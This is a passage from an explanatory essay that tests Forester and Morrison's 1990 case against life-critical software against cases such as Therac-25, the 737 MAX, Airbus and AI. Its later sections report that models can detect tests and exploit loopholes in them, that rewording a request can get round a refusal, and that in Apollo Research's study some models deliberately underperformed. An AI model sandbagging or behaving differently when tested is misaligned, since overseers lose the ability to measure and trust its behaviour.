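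Even the program that checks the proofs can have bugs. In October 2026, the creator of Lean, a widely used proof language, reported that AI agents had found some in Lean's checker. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, responded partly by adding redundancy. Users can now recheck their work with four additional checkers, one of which comes with its own proof of consistency.

### Therac-25 and the Black Hawk

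The strongest of the deadly cases Forester and Morrison cite is the Therac-25, a Canadian radiation-therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing at least three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, in 1993, found deadly coding errors. At a hospital in Texas, an operator who chose the wrong type of beam and corrected the entry within about eight seconds could trigger an overdose, because the program missed part of the correction. Another accident, in Washington State, happened because a one-byte counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the program skip a safety check.

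This looks just like a discrete-state device failing in the way Forester described. But an older model, the Therac-20, had the same editing bug and did not overdose anyone because separate hardware safeguards shut off the beam. The manufacturer left those safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The company's safety analysis had largely ignored software errors, and it told worried hospitals that the machine could not have caused an overdose. Leveson and Turner warned against blaming the accidents on any single bug. Their account supports the rule that software should never be a patient's only protection against a lethal dose, which is narrower than Forester and Morrison's rule.

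The case of the Black Hawk, an American Army helicopter, is much weaker. Forester and Morrison repeated press reports from 1987 that linked five crashes and 22 deaths to its "fly-by-wire" controls. But the main controls of the 1980s Black Hawk were mechanical and hydraulic, and a version with full fly-by-wire first flew in 2008. Electric signals did move a large horizontal surface on the tail, and some people suspected that strong radio transmissions could interfere with them. The Army added shielding but did not accept that interference had caused the crashes. If interference did cause them, the fault lay in poorly protected electronics, and software testing would not have found it.

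### Boeing and Airbus

The worst software-related air disasters came decades later, when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Coding errors did not cause the crashes. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

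MCAS did what its specification required, but the specification was dangerous. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds, but most pilots had never heard of MCAS. A formal proof that the code matched the specification would have succeeded, and three computers running the code would have produced the same output. Boeing fixed MCAS by changing the requirements, so it now compares both sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time it detects a steep pitch.

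Leveson gives a similar example from space. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, they produced brief false signals, as engineers knew they would. The software treated these as a landing, just as its designers had specified, and shut down the engines too early. Such mistakes don't require a digital machine, since Boeing could have built the same dangerous function out of relays. But software makes complicated functions easy to add, and people then fail to foresee how those functions interact. That part of the 1990 argument, about complexity, has held up better than the part about digital machines.

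The Airbus recall is the best recent evidence for the digital part of the argument. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 suddenly dropped in flight, injuring at least 15 people. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer, and on 28 November it told airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft before flying them again. A single stored digit changed by a particle is the sort of small fault with a large effect that Forester had in mind. For most of the aircraft, the repair meant reinstalling the previous software, which took a few hours. The computers themselves had not changed, so the danger from such a fault depended on how well the software coped with it. Nobody died, and the airlines finished nearly all the work within days.

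### The missing denominator

Critics can fairly object that Forester and Morrison's collection of failures leaves out the number of systems that ran without trouble and the people whom computers saved. Times Higher Education's reviewer raised the point in 1995, noting that computers had directly caused surprisingly few deaths. The Therac-25 had injured six people, while the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which had nothing to do with computers, had killed thousands.

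Aviation now has good data on deaths relative to the amount of flying. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying was about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. Better engines, training and weather forecasts account for part of the improvement, so the figures don't show that computers made flying safer. They do rule out the idea that computers made it much more dangerous. Butler and Finelli had predicted that, without a major change in methods, major disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency", but airline disasters became less frequent. On the roads, the American safety agency estimated that electronic stability control, in which a computer brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, saved nearly 2,000 lives in 2015. A strict ban on life-critical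 computing would have prohibited it.

The best reply is that an average over old systems is weak evidence about a new one. Computers already had an excellent record in aviation when the 737 MAX entered service, but it crashed twice in roughly half a million flights before regulators grounded it. That is about four fatal crashes per million flights, when the rate for airliners in general was well below one. A new system gets enough use to measure its failure rate only after people have taken the risk, and Butler and Finelli's arithmetic explains why testing can't provide that much use beforehand. Deaths may also be undercounted, because a hospital that doesn't suspect its software will attribute a death from a wrong dose to another cause.

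That reply justifies caution about new software, especially where no independent safeguard exists, but not keeping computers out of every life-critical use. The reply is strongest where even one failure would be unacceptable and the system cannot build up a safe record first. Nuclear command is such a case, and Leveson's advice there is close to Forester and Morrison's. She recommends using as little software as possible wherever simpler hardware can do the job.

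## How do their doubts about artificial intelligence compare with today's debates?

When Forester and Morrison gave artificial intelligence a chapter in *Computer Ethics*, the term mostly meant expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules taken from specialists. An expert system for car repairs might contain the rule "if the engine turns over but won't start, check the fuel". Today's AI models learn from huge amounts of data and can do far more. Their complaint about hype was accurate about the sellers of expert systems, but it was a poor guide to what AI could become. Forester and Morrison's arguments about the reliability of computers in general apply better to today's models.

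### The chapter on AI

The dust jacket of the 1990 edition put only one of its listed subjects, "artificial intelligence", in quotation marks. Meyer (1990), in *Summary of "Computer Ethics"*, copied out the jacket and the contents list for an online newsletter. The AI chapter begins with what AI and intelligence are, then covers expert systems, legal problems and newer developments. It includes an ethics section on whether AI is a proper goal, and its conclusion is headed "the limits of hype". Forester and Morrison kept these headings in the second edition but dropped an appendix on autonomous systems and "Star Wars", the popular name for the missile shield that Parnas had criticised.

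The legal problems were probably about who was to blame. If a doctor follows bad advice from an expert system, the doctor, the seller, the programmer and the specialist who supplied the rule can each blame the others.

*The Limits of Hype*, a page in an undated Swarthmore College student project, gives a second-hand account of what Forester and Morrison argued about AI hype. The project's bibliography lists the 1994 edition of their book. According to the students, Forester and Morrison argued that AI had been prone to exaggerated claims and predictions since its beginnings, more so than most other fields. The students also credit them with the phrase "wall of pro-AI propaganda". They add that such propaganda keeps money flowing to researchers, but it is unclear whether that point comes from the book.

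### Hype in the expert-system years

Forester had good evidence that forecasters were exaggerating. In his Zurich speech, he noted that analysts had expected more than 250,000 industrial robots in the United States by 1990. The actual number was 37,000, and some of those were already with scrap dealers. He also cited a writer named Brody, who had checked market researchers' old forecasts for AI and other products and found that some were hundreds of times too high. The market researchers had got most of their information from inventors and vendors.

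Expert systems did not last well either. Grandon Gill (1995), in *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?*, followed up commercial systems from the early and mid-1980s and found that only about a third were still thriving in 1992. Some of the others declined because companies lost the people who maintained the rules, and others because users never accepted them or managers moved on to something else. Gill did not find that most of them had failed technically or lost money. Buyers had reason to feel oversold, even though many of the programs had done what they were meant to do.

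A bad record of forecasts is a reason to distrust the next predicted date, but it doesn't show that machines will never do what was forecast. Swarthmore's students quote the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline and three years after the second edition of *Computer Ethics*.

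### What AI can do in 2026

In 1992 Forester said that information technology allowed people to "gather, store and transmit information in vast quantity, but not to interpret it", according to Elon University's database of old predictions. He thought the world needed "more intelligence technology" to make sense of its documents and statistics. Chatbots now routinely interpret both, so Forester correctly anticipated what people would want, though he was wrong if he thought it was far-fetched.

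AI can also now do much more than summarise documents. By late 2026, AI agents were writing long proofs about software, such as those for Signal's cryptography. Proofs like these had been too expensive for most projects when people had to write them.

Brody's warning about vendors matters less for work like this, because outsiders can check a proof without trusting the company that announced it. It is harder to check how useful AI is in ordinary work, so the complaint about hype still partly applies there.

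AI has been slow to raise profits. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2025* (November 2025), only 39% of respondents reported that AI had affected their company's operating profit. Forester made a similar observation about computers in 1991, when he said it was hard to detect any productivity gain from them. American productivity growth then picked up in the second half of the 1990s, and economists gave computers much of the credit. The McKinsey figure is therefore a reason to doubt that AI will raise profits as soon as its sellers claim, but it is weak evidence about how much AI will eventually be worth.

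### Testing what nobody fully understands

The bibliography of Forester and Morrison's 1990 paper includes an item on AI in medical diagnosis and aviation, so they had at least come across AI in life-critical uses. Their argument that nobody can fully test a complex program applies more strongly to today's AI than to the software of 1990.

A programmer can read an ordinary program line by line, though it may take years. A large AI model's behavior depends mostly on billions of numbers that a training process adjusted and nobody chose individually. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts describe how hard it is even for developers to explain or predict how their models behave.

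Language models are hard to test because they can be asked so many different questions. Counting the paths through the code, the usual way to show that a program is untestable, doesn't capture this difficulty. A neural network, the type of program behind these models, does roughly the same arithmetic whatever the question, so a tester could run nearly every line of its code with a single question and learn almost nothing about how it answers others. Models read text in short chunks called tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, and rewording a request can be enough to get a model to do something it had refused to do.

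Butler and Finelli's calculation still applies, because it treats the program as a black box. But it assumes that the program behaves the same way in tests as in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, even three billion hours of testing without a failure would not show that it is safe.

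People had worried about unrealistic tests of AI before. *Will we let expert systems into our lives?*, a column from the expert-system years, quotes a British report by the Council for Science and Society on a system for managing battles. Nobody could test it in a realistic setting, so the Council concluded that people could not know whether it would work "until it is too late".

People are also putting AI to use before anyone can vouch for it, as they did with earlier computers. Thomas thought the book was most valuable for showing how far policy and social attitudes had fallen behind computers. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar lag for AI, whose abilities change faster than researchers can gather evidence about the risks. Governments risk choosing the wrong rules if they act before the evidence is good, or acting too late if they wait for it.

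### Parnas on AI

Parnas, whose arguments about software had anticipated Forester and Morrison's, applied similar reasoning to AI in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which does not cite them. He mainly criticized the use of heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work but have no theory behind them. He argued that people can use heuristics safely because they will usually ignore a rule when following it would be stupid, whereas a computer will follow it anyway.

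Parnas gave the example of a doctoral thesis he examined in 1967, on a program that supposedly understood drawings and could answer questions such as whether there was a triangle inside a rectangle. It worked when its author demonstrated it, but when Parnas tried it himself, he repeatedly found inputs that made it fail. Simon, who had supervised the work, replied that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users". AI companies now pay people to act as antagonistic users before they release a model, but Parnas's objection still applies, because failing to find a bad input does not show that none exists.

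Parnas also warned that programs that almost always work can be dangerous, because people come to depend on them and may not notice a failure. This warning fits AI better than a warning about total failure. A chatbot can keep running and give a wrong dose in the same fluent prose as a right one, and a nurse who has seen it be right a hundred times has less reason to check.

Parnas was much less reliable about what AI could do. He wrote that conventional programs were generally more efficient than neural networks, and that computers had not solved the problem of reading the distorted characters that websites used to keep out automated visitors. Google researchers had already reported in 2014 that a neural network could read the hardest of the company's puzzles 99.8% of the time. His case for distrusting heuristics doesn't depend on these mistakes, since a program can be very capable and still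 fail without warning.

Parnas made an exception for heuristics that choose among several acceptable answers, which helps explain why AI has done so well at writing proofs. Any valid proof will do, and a separate program can reject invalid ones, so engineers can use a proof from an AI model even if they would not trust that model to run a reactor. Hospitals have no such program to check most medical advice.

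### Dangers the reliability argument leaves out

In the inherent-unreliability argument, a fault is a mistake somebody made in a program, and a programmer who finds it can correct it. An AI model learns its behaviour, so when it does something wrong there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Its developers can train it further, but that may change other behaviour too, so they have to test it again. The textbook's section on newer developments may have covered neural networks, which were popular again by 1990, but the abstract of the 1990 paper does not suggest that learned behaviour needs a separate argument.

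AI can also do harm by working well. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help a company fix its software, but it can help a criminal break in just as much. Making the model more reliable would increase this danger. The question "Is AI a proper goal?" has therefore changed its meaning. Swarthmore's students report that the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus thought it unethical to continue research on rule-based AI because it had repeatedly failed. Many people who now want to stop or slow AI research fear that it will succeed.

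Some writers of the period saw that programs could cause trouble without breaking down. *Expert systems present a moral maze*, a June 1989 column on the Council for Science and Society's report, describes a market in which all the trading computers sell at once and prices "sink like a rock". This could happen even if each computer followed its rules correctly.

The largest gap concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Apollo Research, 2024) describes a staged test in which some models deliberately did badly at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove that skill. Forester and Morrison's account of failure does not cover this, because the models kept running and their behaviour did not come from an error somebody had typed. Redundancy may not help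 much, because several copies of a model share the same training and so may all have the same unwanted aim, which would be a common-mode failure.

Alignment is partly an old problem, since engineers have always written some requirements that turned out to be wrong, and MCAS did what its specification required. The newer part is that an AI system may be able to tell when engineers are testing it, which MCAS could not do. The idea of a machine with the wrong purpose was already available in 1990. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people who build a machine they cannot easily stop should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

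### Conditions instead of a ban

Governments have mostly not applied Forester and Morrison's advice to AI. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lets companies sell AI for many life-critical uses if they meet certain conditions. Its "high-risk" category includes AI that ranks emergency calls, helps keep power and water supplies safe, or acts as a safety component in many medical devices. Companies must manage the risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust the machine too much, the habit Forester complained about in 1991.

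Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The European Parliament and the member states have since backed delaying the rules until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

The Act does ban some uses outright, including certain kinds of social scoring and harmful manipulation. Unreliability is not the main reason for these bans, since a system that manipulates people does more harm the better it works. Where the EU worries that AI might fail, it has usually imposed conditions rather than a ban. The column on the Council's report came closer to this approach than Forester and Morrison did. *Expert systems present a moral maze* is most critical of expert systems that control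 equipment, such as missiles and power stations, without human intervention.

### AI and nuclear weapons

The AI Act does not cover military uses. A few governments have instead made political commitments about nuclear weapons, the subject of Morrison's 1984 article. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. Neither commitment is a treaty or includes Russia.

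These promises reserve a decision for people, which is closer to the 1990 advice than anything in the EU's high-risk rules, but they still let computers shape what those people believe. In *Computer Says, "War"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect AI to enter decisions about going to war through automated self-defence and through systems that advise the people deciding. They also point to a widespread tendency to see the latest AI as increasingly human, which could make its advice harder to dismiss.

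People were also in control during the false alert of June 1980. According to Borning, a display at the bomber command showed two submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the officers telephoned the separate command that ran the warning sensors and learned that it had no sign of an attack. If an AI system had combined the display and the sensor reports into one assessment, the officers might have had nothing independent to check it against.
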